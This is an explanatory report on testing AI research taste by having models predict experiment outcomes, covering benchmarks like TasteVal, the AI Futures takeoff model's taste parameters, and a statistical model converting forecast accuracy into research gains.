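# Predicting experimental results as a measure of AI research taste

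## What is research taste, and why measure it by prediction?

Research taste is the skill of choosing problems to work on, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Scientists have long used the word for something close to instinct. A passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprinted from an older book describes taste as a kind of aesthetic sense: a person feels that a line of work is worth following, perhaps without knowing why, and only the results can show how reliable the feeling was. In AI research the word has taken on a more practical meaning. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building new AI systems, and estimating how fast that process could go requires some idea of how good they are at the parts that call for judgement. Researchers who build takeoff models, which project how fast AI capabilities would grow once AI does AI research, give taste a number, but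 they have mostly had to guess it.

One proposed improvement is to describe an experiment to an AI system without showing it the result, ask it to predict the result, and score the prediction against what happened. This test is simple to run, but it is harder to tell whether a high score means good taste.

### Taste and implementation

The definition of taste above comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of taste for AI models. *TasteVal* separates taste from implementation, which means writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment.

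One of their sample tasks illustrates the difference. The researcher has to pick the training text for a small language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The researcher has a pool of about 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of raw web text in nine languages and may train on 500 million of them. The task fixes the model's architecture and the training script. The score is the model's average prediction error on clean, unseen text, with every language counting equally. The pool holds about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, and much of the pool is spam, cookie notices and machine translation.

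Jaffe and Sherburn show an obvious first experiment, which divides the training budget equally among the nine languages, about 55.5 million tokens each, and filters nothing. To fill Zulu's share, the model has to read the entire Zulu pool between four and five times. That repetition might help with Zulu, or it might waste tokens that could have gone to Turkish. Filtering out the spam might help more than any change to the mix of languages. The researcher needs taste to decide which of these ideas to test first and to interpret the results, since a small fall in the error could come from the new data selection or from chance differences between training runs.

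Implementation starts once the researcher has specified the experiment. Someone then has to write the script that builds the selection, launch the training run, notice if it crashes, check that the finished model loads, and report the error for each language. In TasteVal, a separate AI agent called the Coder does this work, and its instructions forbid it from making any research decision the researcher left open. Two researchers could use the same Coder and the same amount of compute and still get very different results because one of them tested better ideas.

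The task description specifies the problem, multilingual data selection, so the choice of what is worth studying has already been made. Making that choice is also part of research taste, but this task does not exercise it. Experimental taste is the remaining part, which is designing experiments and learning from them once the problem is fixed.

AI companies draw the line between engineering and research in roughly the same place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, divides building a frontier model into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results, and working out what to try next). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Building and running are implementation, while deciding and analysing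 belong to taste. Design involves both, because it includes engineering specifications as well as research ideas. In practice, implementation and taste are hard to separate in other phases too. A bug that ruins a training run can look just like a bad idea, and a researcher who never sees the code may draw the wrong lesson from the failed run.

### Why taste matters more when AI writes the code

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, points out that research output has not necessarily risen as much as code output, since coding is only part of the job. Using standard economic assumptions,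 he concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but that doesn't shorten the run itself, which occupies expensive chips until it finishes. Anthropic's essay argues that because doing the work now takes almost no human time but still uses compute, the question becomes which experiments are worth running. OpenAI likewise expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments already account for much of the spending on research and development compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, found in March 2026 that final training runs, which produce the models companies release, took only a small share of this spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

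Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 training runs a month, but its staff only have time to code 50 experiments. It can run all of them, and a poor idea wastes little more than the time spent coding it. Now suppose agents can code 1,000 experiments a month. The laboratory can run only 100 of them, so its progress depends on which ones it chooses. Choosing better experiments still helps as much as before, even though faster coding no longer does.

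Anthropic counters that flashes of insight such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress between them is incremental. On this view, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and their speed depends mostly on their tools and resources. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, Anthropic expects progress to keep accelerating, because people could spend their time setting directions while Claude does everything else. This is a fair reply to the view that AI research depends on genius, but a weaker reply to the argument from scarce compute, because a laboratory that advances by scaling things up still has to choose what to scale, and it makes that choice far more often than it has an insight like the Transformer.

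### The case for prediction

Taste is hard to measure directly because the test is slow. According to *Research Taste Exercises*, a page of advice for people who want to improve their judgement, it often takes several months of work to find out whether a research idea is any good. The page suggests a quicker substitute, writing down a list of ideas and asking a respected mentor to rate them.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests AI models on much the same principle. It uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model scores a point when it picks the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. Any such test is limited because nobody knows the right answer. At first, the researchers agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance. Agreement rose a good deal after Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and kept only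 confident judgements with a clear gap between the two proposals. But a perfect score would still only show that a model matched the experts' opinions, which could be wrong.

A prediction about an experiment's result can be checked against a fact instead of an opinion. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting which of two methods is better at jailbreaking a model, or getting it to ignore its safety rules. Anyone who doubts the answer can implement both methods and count how often each succeeds.

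Often the results needed to check a prediction are already published. Wen and colleagues took thousands of pairs of ideas from conference papers, together with their measured results, and ran none of the experiments themselves. Human researchers can also save months of work by using other people's results. *Research Taste Exercises* suggests watching what happens when others try an idea you once had, and comparing the outcome with what you expected.

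Prediction also helps directly with the job of taste, which is choosing what to work on. A researcher who already knows that reading the Zulu text four or five times over will do more harm than good can skip that run and use the time for something else. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly argue that an accurate forecaster saves compute for the experiments whose outcomes are uncertain. Wen and colleagues think that any accuracy clearly above chance would be useful, since it would help a laboratory decide what to try first. In the old passage on scientific taste, too, the person with a flair for choosing profitable lines of work can see further than others where the work is leading.

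A prediction score is what social scientists call an operational measure, a number produced by a set procedure that stands in for a quality nobody can observe directly. A school examination, for example, is an operational measure of mathematical ability. A good measure tracks the quality it stands for, so that people with higher scores really do have more of it. An examination does this less well if pupils can raise their marks by memorising old papers. A good measure also covers all of the quality. An examination made up entirely of algebra may rank pupils very well on algebra and give no information about their geometry. AI benchmarks have a poor record of meeting these requirements. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and judged that very few offer a rigorous evaluation.

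Both questions apply to prediction. A model might forecast well because it has learned a pattern in the published literature, such as that the newer of two methods usually wins, which would help it little in choosing between two new ideas of its own. Prediction also leaves out the part of taste involved in thinking of an experiment, since the forecaster is given one that somebody else designed, on a problem somebody else chose.

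### Terms used in the forecasting studies

Most of the forecasters in these studies are language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often try to improve these models' forecasts through fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs of older research ideas, each pair labelled with the winner. Retrieval gives the model relevant documents to read before it answers, without changing the model itself.

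Contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data, can let the model "predict" a paper's results from memory, in which case its score doesn't measure foresight. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in every test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data contains nothing. They put that date at 1 June 2024. A search engine can also find the paper that holds the answer, so they barred their system from retrieving anything published after the cut-off.

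The simplest score is pairwise accuracy, which is how often a forecaster picks the better of two options. Random guessing scores 50%, but the scoring rule can change that baseline. Language models sometimes change their answer when the two options swap places, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and gave credit only when the model chose the better option both times. A model that guessed randomly and independently each time would score 25% under that rule.

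Pairwise accuracy shows which idea a forecaster prefers but not by how much, as Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They ask for a numerical forecast instead, and their main score is R², the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two follow a straight line. A correlation of 0.6 gives an R² of 0.36. An R² of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none.

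This version of R² takes no account of whether the forecasts are the right size. Someone who always predicts exactly half of the true change gets a perfect 1. For that reason Bansal and colleagues also report the slope of the line that relates predicted changes to actual ones, which would be 0.5 in this case and 1 for a forecaster who gets the sizes right. There is a stricter version of R², which compares the forecaster's errors with those of somebody who predicts the average every time:

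R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

If the true changes average zero, the person who predicts half of each change is off by the other half. The squared errors then add up to a quarter of the squared changes, so the stricter R² is 0.75. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that this R² never exceeds the squared correlation. It can fall below zero when the forecasts do worse than predicting the average every time.

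Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often it is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 forecasts it makes with 80% confidence will come true. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. One that gives 50% to both sides of every pair is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to run. A laboratory needs accuracy to find the better experiments, and calibration to know when it can trust a forecast enough to skip an experiment.

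## What do takeoff models mean by research taste?

The AI Futures Model, a takeoff model released in December 2025, has a separate number for research taste, defined broadly to include setting research directions. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The model forecasts when AI could take over all the coding at a leading AI company, when it could match the best human researchers, and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work. Taste matters most in the later stages, once AI chooses the experiments as well as coding them.

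### Taste times throughput

The model's central quantity is research effort:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is how much experimentation a laboratory does with its compute and labour. Taste is how much the laboratory gains from each experiment. A laboratory with a taste of 2 that runs 50 experiments a month makes the same progress as one with a taste of 1 that runs 100.

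Throughput depends on compute and coding labour, which both have diminishing returns and can only partly replace each other. Even if coding labour keeps pace, throughput rises with only about the 0.65 power of experiment compute, so doubling that compute raises throughput by at most 57%. A laboratory would need at least 2.9 times the compute to match a doubling of taste.

Research effort improves software efficiency, written S, which is how much capability a laboratory gets out of a given amount of training compute:

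rate of increase of S = S^(1−β) × research effort

The number β describes how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is research effort divided by S^β. With the December model's median β of 0.315, a laboratory needs about 24% more research effort after each doubling of S to keep S growing at the same percentage rate, because 2^0.315 is about 1.24.

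The model's main measure of AI capability is effective compute, which is software efficiency multiplied by training compute. More capable AI supplies more coding labour and better taste, both of which increase research effort, creating a feedback loop.

### The human scale

Taste is measured relative to the median human researcher, who has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so they make 3.7 times as much progress with the same experiment throughput. The developers assume that taste is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so moving up one standard deviation always multiplies taste by the same factor.

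The 99.9th percentile lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.5. A researcher one standard deviation above the median, who has better taste than 84% of colleagues, gets about 1.5 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. A researcher two standard deviations above gets 2.3 times as much, and a researcher one standard deviation below gets about two thirds as much.

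AI systems sit on the same scale. Their position, in standard deviations above the human median, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

AI taste in standard deviations = slope × log(effective compute) + constant

Each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of standard deviations, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, so taste grows by a fixed percentage with each doubling. AI taste is proportional to effective compute raised to the power m, where m is the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. The December median for m was 0.248, so doubling effective compute improves an AI's taste by about 19%. A tenfold increase improves it by about 77%, or roughly 1.35 standard deviations.

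Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a similar guess from outside the group of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, with huge error bars. The same increase also allows three times as many copies of the AI and a small gain in speed.

The model's "superintelligent AI researcher" milestone is twice as far above the top human researcher as that person is above the median. This puts it 9.3 standard deviations above the median, with a taste of 3.7 cubed, or about 51. The model also has an upper limit on taste, which slows its growth at very high levels but makes little difference near the human range.

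### The taste-only singularity

Once AI does all the research, better taste produces better AI, which has better taste still. Improvements also become harder to find, however, so this loop can either speed up or slow down. To see which happens, hold the laboratory's compute and coding labour fixed. Effective compute then grows only through software efficiency, and taste rises in proportion to S^m. Putting this into the growth equation gives:

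rate of increase of S = constant × S^(1−β) × S^m

percentage growth rate of S = constant × S^(m−β)

If m is greater than β, each doubling of S takes less time than the one before, which the developers call a taste-only singularity; if m is smaller, each doubling takes longer. With the December medians, doubling software efficiency makes the AI's taste 19% better, but keeping up the pace requires 24% more research effort, so progress slows.

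It slows a little with each doubling of software efficiency, by about 5%. Taste needs about four of those doublings to double once, and the delays compound:

time for one doubling of taste ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(β/m − 1)

For β = 0.315 and m = 0.248 the ratio is about 1.2, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. But when the developers ran many simulations with parameters drawn from their ranges of uncertainty, the doublings sped up in 38% of them, and in 17% each doubling took less than about 70% as long as the one before. The group's earlier model for *AI 2027* had roughly that speed-up, and the developers attribute most of the difference between the two models' results to the newer model's lower estimate of how fast AI taste improves.

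*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, which predates the equations, describes the same loop and argues that taste has plenty of room to grow. According to the essay, the very best researchers may have ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, even though their brains and experience are nearly the same. If such small differences matter so much, larger changes to the design of a mind could matter far more. In the AI Futures Model, taste varies much less among humans. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has only about 2.2 times the taste of one at the 90th.

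Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has a similar condition for software research as a whole. Progress accelerates if r, the returns to software research, is greater than 1. In the taste-only case, r would be m divided by β, or about 0.79 with the December medians. Forethought's r covers more than taste, since it also accounts for diminishing returns from adding researchers who work in parallel.

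The slope matters so much because m and β are close together and both are exponents. Raising the slope by 27%, with nothing else changed, would make m equal to β. Suppose the first doubling of taste takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, five doublings take about seven and a half years. If each takes 30% less time than the one before, five take under three years. In theory, an endless series of these shrinking doublings would finish in three years and four months, though in practice taste would reach its upper limit before then.

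The latest parameters differ enough to change the answer. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the developers, raised his slope and his figure for top researchers after seeing early results from TasteVal. The same results influenced his colleague Brendan Halstead's estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, kept his slope because it was already higher than theirs. The table below uses their medians to calculate m and the change in doubling time, with β held at 0.315.

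| Forecaster | Slope | Taste of a top researcher | m | Each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

The slopes in the table appear to cover a larger step than a tenfold increase in effective compute, because Lifland's earlier value of 2.1 corresponds to only 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The unit doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only the ratios between slopes. The results are rough, since each forecaster works with a range of values and may prefer a different β. But they show that three people who built the same model can disagree about whether the loop speeds up or slows down, even when their slopes differ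 by less than a third. Jaffe and Sherburn get a bigger change by putting TasteVal's measured slope into the model, which raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%.

A fast takeoff doesn't require this singularity, because real laboratories keep adding compute. With Lifland's parameters, the median simulation in the December model went from fully automated coding to superintelligence in five years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and doesn't rely on superhuman taste. At current rates of growth in compute and algorithms, it still projects 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. A laboratory has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. The December model left out this delay, but the August version includes it, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

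### Where the numbers come from

The developers say that only some of their parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. To set the slope, they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This evidence is indirect, because an AI could go from average to expert quickly at one skill and slowly at another. Kokotajlo checked the level of taste in his own forecast at May 2030, when his parameters have AI speeding up coding about tenfold. In the forecast, AI at that point has the taste of the median researcher at an AI company, which sounded about right to him.

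Evidence about coding has been easier to find than evidence about taste. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reasons were new measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete and his impression of a new Claude model. His parameters for the later stages, where taste matters, changed only slightly.

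Estimates of the gap between median and top researchers come from surveys. The survey of AI laboratory researchers behind *AI 2027* can be read in two ways that are easy to confuse. Replacing everyone at a real laboratory with top researchers would multiply its progress by 2.5, while doing the same at a hypothetical laboratory with only median researchers would multiply progress by 6.25. A modeller working on the returns to software research at first mistakenly used 2.5 instead of 6.25. After the correction, a tenfold increase in effective compute was estimated to multiply productivity by 2.2 rather than 1.5.

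The AI Futures Model also uses a survey of 12 respondents to check the lognormal form. If taste is lognormal, one standard deviation should be worth the same factor everywhere on the scale. The check compares the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 and 0.95 if the best of 100, both close to the expected 1. The developers advise treating this result with great caution. Twelve opinions are weak evidence even about human researchers, and they can't show whether the same pattern holds for an AI far beyond human level.

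Thomas Kwa raised this problem after going through the model with its developers. He said he had no idea whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would really find ideas 50 times better. The developers replied that the exponential is a good approximation around the human range and that their limits on taste constrain it at higher levels. His question remains open for taste above the human range, which matters most to a taste-only singularity because that by definition begins after AI has matched the best humans.

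Kwa also doubted how the model combines the taste of everyone at a laboratory. In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the laboratory's taste is the average across all positions, with the replaced ones counted at the AI's level. Before any replacement the average is about 1.09, slightly above the median because a lognormal distribution extends further above its median than below it. When the AI reaches the human median and has replaced half the staff, the average is only about 1.23. It rises faster later, as the AI overtakes the better researchers.

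Under this rule, one researcher in a thousand with a taste of 3.7 adds only about 0.25% to the laboratory's taste. Kwa thinks the best people contribute much more than their share because they set directions for everyone else. The *AI 2027* survey gives this view some support. Dividing 6.25 by 2.5 implies that a real laboratory already makes 2.5 times as much progress as one staffed only by median researchers, whereas under simple averaging the advantage is 9%. The developers had meant to try another rule but ran out of time. They said a more faithful version would be complicated because it would have to track how much compute each researcher controls. Their model also leaves out the possibility that human and AI taste work better together than either does alone.

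Kwa also questioned separating taste from throughput, because a superhuman researcher might learn the same thing from smaller experiments that need less compute. Another reader of the model suggested treating taste as a stock of experience that grows as researchers see experiments and loses value as the field moves on. In the AI Futures Model, an AI's taste depends on effective compute alone, so recent experiments improve it only by making the AI more capable.

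### Taste as the best of several options

An earlier simulation by the same group defined taste more concretely. *Pseudocode for the model* begins with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has an expected gain in algorithmic efficiency and times for designing it, writing the software, running it and analysing the results. Ten research teams work through the pool, each running up to three experiments at once. When a team is ready to start another, it draws T experiments at random, where T is the team's taste, and runs the best of them.

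The team ranks its options by expected efficiency gain divided by serial time, which includes design, coding and analysis but not running time. Two experiments that promise the same gain and need the same serial time rank equally, even if one finishes overnight and the other occupies the chips for a month. A footnote says that the ranking should ideally include running time too, but that simply adding all the times together made things worse. The omission is awkward when compute, rather than coding time, limits a laboratory.

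A taste of 2 means different things in the simulation and in the later AI Futures Model. A team with a taste of 1 chooses at random in the simulation, while 1 is the median researcher's taste in the AI Futures Model. Doubling taste in the AI Futures Model doubles research effort. Doubling the number of draws in the simulation may achieve much less, depending on how the experiments differ.

Suppose half the experiments in the pool are worth 1 unit of progress and half are worth 3, and all take the same time. A random choice yields 2 units on average. The better of two draws yields 2.5 and the best of four almost 2.9, but even the best of a hundred can't yield more than 3. Suppose instead that only one experiment in a thousand is worth anything. Two draws include a valuable one almost twice as often as a single draw does, and a hundred draws about 95 times as often. On average, the best of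 T draws can't be worth more than T times the average experiment, and it comes close to that limit only when good experiments are rare.

In the pseudocode, all teams have the same taste, T, and making it vary between teams is still on the to-do list. Rising effective compute shortens design, coding, monitoring and analysis but doesn't change T, so the simulation has no feedback loop in which better AI leads to better taste.

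The team also always ranks its options correctly, because it can see the expected gain of every experiment it draws. Real researchers have to estimate that gain, and a team with a hundred options and poor estimates might do no better than one choosing at random. A reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* suggests training AI systems on the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which would be very hard with people. The laboratory could then use the systems' predictions to choose experiments partly by value of information, which is how much running an experiment first is expected to improve a decision.

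## How much research progress is an accurate forecast worth?

An accurate forecast is worth more to a laboratory with a hundred ideas to choose from than to one with two or three. We can calculate how much more with a standard statistical model of selection. The same model converts a forecaster's accuracy into T in the takeoff pseudocode, which is the number of random experiments from which a team picks the best. The worked examples below apply the model to hypothetical cases made up for this report.

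### Running the top-ranked idea

Suppose a laboratory has n ideas and enough compute to test one. Each idea has a true value, meaning the improvement it would bring, and a forecast of that value. Suppose also that forecasts and true values are jointly normal. Both follow a bell curve, and the average true value rises linearly with the forecast. Both are in standard deviations from the average idea.

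The slope of the line is the correlation between forecasts and true values, written ρ (the Greek letter rho):

true value = ρ × forecast + error

The error averages zero at every level of the forecast. If ρ is 0.5, ideas with a forecast of 2 turn out to be worth 1 on average, though some do much better and others much worse. The laboratory runs the idea with the highest forecast, so:

expected value of the chosen idea = ρ × expected maximum of n draws

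The expected maximum is how far the largest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the curve's mean, on average. The reference table *Expected values of normal order statistics* lists it as 0.56 standard deviations for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) uses the same rule to speed up database searches and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

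A perfect forecaster (ρ = 1) gets the whole expected maximum, while one with ρ = 0.5 gets half of it. Bansal and colleagues state the rule in terms of R², with the top-ranked idea bringing, on average, √R² times the gain from the best idea. Both gains are relative to the average idea, so if the average idea does harm, a laboratory could get half the possible gain and still make its model worse.

### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

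Many studies report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation, but under the same assumptions one gives the other. Draw two ideas at random from the pool. The forecaster picks the better one whenever the difference between the two forecasts has the same sign as the difference between the two true values. These differences also follow bell curves, and their correlation is again ρ. The chance that they share a sign is:

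accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula comes from geometry. Two normal quantities with correlation ρ behave like the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where the cosine of the angle between the lines is ρ. The shadows have opposite signs when the arrow points between the perpendiculars to the two lines, which happens with probability equal to the angle divided by π. When ρ is 0, the lines are at right angles and the shadows have opposite signs half the time. As ρ approaches 1, the angle and the probability of opposite signs both approach 0.

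Statisticians call this Greiner's relation, after a 1909 paper. Van Doorn, Ly and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's τ Using a Latent Normal Approach*, give it for Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. According to *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023), the relation holds for normal distributions and also for some with tails too heavy for an ordinary correlation to exist.

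Turning the formula round gives the correlation:

ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

Two of the scores from the studies of machine learning ideas, 64.4% and 77% accuracy, imply correlations (ρ) of about 0.44 and 0.75. The more accurate forecaster gains about 70% more from the same list of ideas, although its accuracy is only 12.6 percentage points higher. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.03 to the correlation when accuracy is close to 50%.

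### How many random runs a forecast replaces

With ten ideas to choose from, the forecaster with 64.4% accuracy picks one that is 0.67 standard deviations better than average. A laboratory without forecasts could get a similar gain by running several randomly chosen ideas and keeping the best. Two runs would gain 0.56 on average and three would gain 0.85, so the forecast is worth between two and three runs. The forecaster with 77% accuracy gains 1.15, about as much as the best of five random runs.

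This comparison converts forecast accuracy, ρ, to the T scale of *Pseudocode for the model*, in which a team sees the true values of T options. The forecaster instead has imperfect estimates for all n options in the pool. The two do equally well when the expected maximum of T draws equals ρ times the expected maximum of n draws.

The table extends the calculation to a pool of a hundred ideas. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected gap between the largest and smallest of a hundred draws. The expected maximum is half that gap, or 2.51.

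| Pairwise accuracy | ρ | Gain with 10 ideas | Equivalent random runs (T) | Gain with 100 ideas | Equivalent random runs (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1 to 2 | 0.77 | 2 to 3 |
| 64.4% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 2 to 3 | 1.10 | 4 to 5 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 3 to 4 | 1.47 | 8 to 9 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.15 | about 5 | 1.88 | 20 to 21 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.46 | 8 to 9 | 2.38 | about 70 |

T can therefore vary widely with the number of ideas, even for the same forecaster. The best model that Bansal and colleagues tested has an R² of 0.49, or a ρ of 0.70. Its forecasts are worth four to five random runs when there are ten ideas to choose from, and about 16 when there are a hundred. The gain rises only from 1.08 to 1.76 standard deviations, but random search has such steeply diminishing returns that matching this increase takes more than three times as many runs.

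For very large pools, Pham gives the expected maximum as roughly √(2 log n). Putting this into the model gives a rule of thumb:

T ≈ n^(R²)

When R² is about one half, T grows roughly as the square root of the number of ideas. This approximation underestimates T for small pools (for a hundred ideas, it gives about 10 instead of 16). Because T also depends on the number of ideas, an accuracy score alone can't determine it.

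A laboratory can improve its choice of ideas by collecting more of them or by forecasting better. With ten ideas and a forecast accuracy of 64.4%, the expected gain is 0.67. Collecting a hundred ideas at the same accuracy raises it to 1.10, while improving the accuracy to 77% with only ten ideas raises it to 1.15. The larger pool also has to be as varied as the smaller one, since ninety near-copies would add little.

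Drug companies face a similar choice when they screen molecules. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses the same kind of model to explain why the cost of each new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while screening became far cheaper. Over much of the range examined, adding 0.1 to the correlation between a screening test and the clinical outcome raised the success rate more than screening ten times as many molecules. When the correlation was very low, even a thousandfold increase in screening helped little.

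### From standard deviations to progress

A takeoff model requires an estimate of how many times faster research goes. To calculate that from a gain in standard deviations, we also need to know how good the average idea is and what the laboratory does with failures.

Suppose half of all ideas help and half do harm, and the laboratory discards any that do harm. A randomly chosen run then brings 0.40 standard deviations of progress on average, because half the runs contribute nothing. If the laboratory uses a forecaster to choose each run from ten ideas, the average rises to about 0.80 when the forecaster is 64.4% accurate, roughly twice the progress per run, and to about 1.18 when it is 77% accurate, roughly three times.

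Forecasts help more when good ideas are rarer. If only 16% of ideas help, the same two forecasters multiply progress per run by almost three and almost five, respectively. Choosing at random then finds so few good ideas that even a moderately accurate forecast is a large improvement. The same accuracy can therefore double progress per run in one field and nearly triple it in another.

### When a few ideas carry most of the gain

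The bell curve describes some kinds of research poorly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced compute by less than a factor of two. By their extrapolation, two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Azevedo and colleagues, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, found a similar pattern in experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where much of the gain came from rare, unpredictable successes.

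Skewed payoffs don't necessarily make forecasts less useful. Suppose the logarithm of an idea's value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that the best tenth of ideas account for about 39% of the total value. If forecasts of the logarithm are as accurate as before, a forecaster with 64.4% accuracy choosing from ten ideas gets 1.8 times the value of an average idea. One with 77% accuracy gets 2.7 times, and a perfect forecaster gets 3.4 times. The two imperfect forecasters are worth about three and almost six random runs, slightly more than when value itself follows a bell curve.

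This result assumes that the forecaster recognises breakthroughs as reliably as it ranks ordinary ideas. For example, a pool of 100 ideas might contain one worth 100 units and 99 worth between 0 and 1. A forecaster that ranks the ordinary ideas perfectly but puts the breakthrough last gets 98% of all pairs right. Yet it chooses an idea worth at most 1 unit, while a random choice is worth about 1.5 units on average. A forecaster that recognises the breakthrough but guesses about everything else gets only 51% of pairs right, but it always chooses the best idea.

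Pairwise accuracy can't separate these cases because it counts every pair equally, whatever the gap in value. As van Doorn and colleagues note, stretching the scale without changing the order doesn't affect a measure based on ranks. A numerical R² gives large gains more weight and would identify the better forecaster here. But if a test includes only one or two breakthroughs, its R² may depend almost entirely on them.

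### Filtered pairs and shared errors

The conversion from accuracy to correlation only works for pairs drawn at random from the pool the laboratory will choose from. Many tests leave out pairs with close results, since chance could have decided which came out ahead, but this makes the test easier. A forecaster that gets 64.4% of random pairs right would get about 72% right on the half with the larger gaps and about 56% on the other half. Putting 72% into the formula would give an estimate for ρ of 0.64 instead of 0.44.

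Other filters make a test harder. Researchers usually discard their worst ideas before they ask for a forecast, so the remaining ideas differ less from one another. If the spread of true values is half as large and the forecaster's errors stay the same size, an accuracy of 77% falls to 66%. So a forecaster that does well on a broad mixture of ideas may be much less helpful with a shortlist.

Wen and colleagues give a model no credit for a pair of ideas if its answer changes when the two ideas swap places. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it half a point, because it is right in one of the two orders. A score of 64.4% under the stricter rule therefore implies a correlation somewhat above 0.44.

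When a forecaster makes the same error on several ideas, how accurate it looks can depend on what is being compared. *Is structure based drug design ready for selectivity optimization?* studies predictions of how strongly a molecule binds to one protein rather than another. If the method overestimates both binding strengths by the same amount, the error cancels when a chemist subtracts one from the other. Similarly, a forecaster that overestimates the benefit of every data filter can still pick the best one.

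The shared error matters again when the laboratory has to choose between topics, such as data filtering and a new network design. Suppose a forecaster gets 77% of pairs right when both ideas are on the same topic, but also misjudges whole topics by amounts typically as large as the differences between ideas on the same topic. If the topics are equally promising, it gets only about 70% of pairs right when the ideas are on different topics. A benchmark that only pairs ideas on the same topic would not reveal this weakness, even though choosing between topics may be the more important decision.

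Forecasters can also share errors with one another. Having a second AI model check the first one's choices adds little if both learned the same mistake from the same papers. Scannell and Bosley found that a second screening test can even lower the share of successes among the molecules that pass, if it agrees closely with the first test and only weakly with the clinical outcome.

The selection model also values each idea on its own, which is a problem when a laboratory combines several. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the improvements they tested would reduce compute needs by a factor of 21.7 if their effects multiplied. Together, the improvements reduced compute needs by a factor of only 7.9. A laboratory that adds its five top-ranked ideas to one model should therefore expect a smaller gain than the five forecasts imply, even if each forecast is right.

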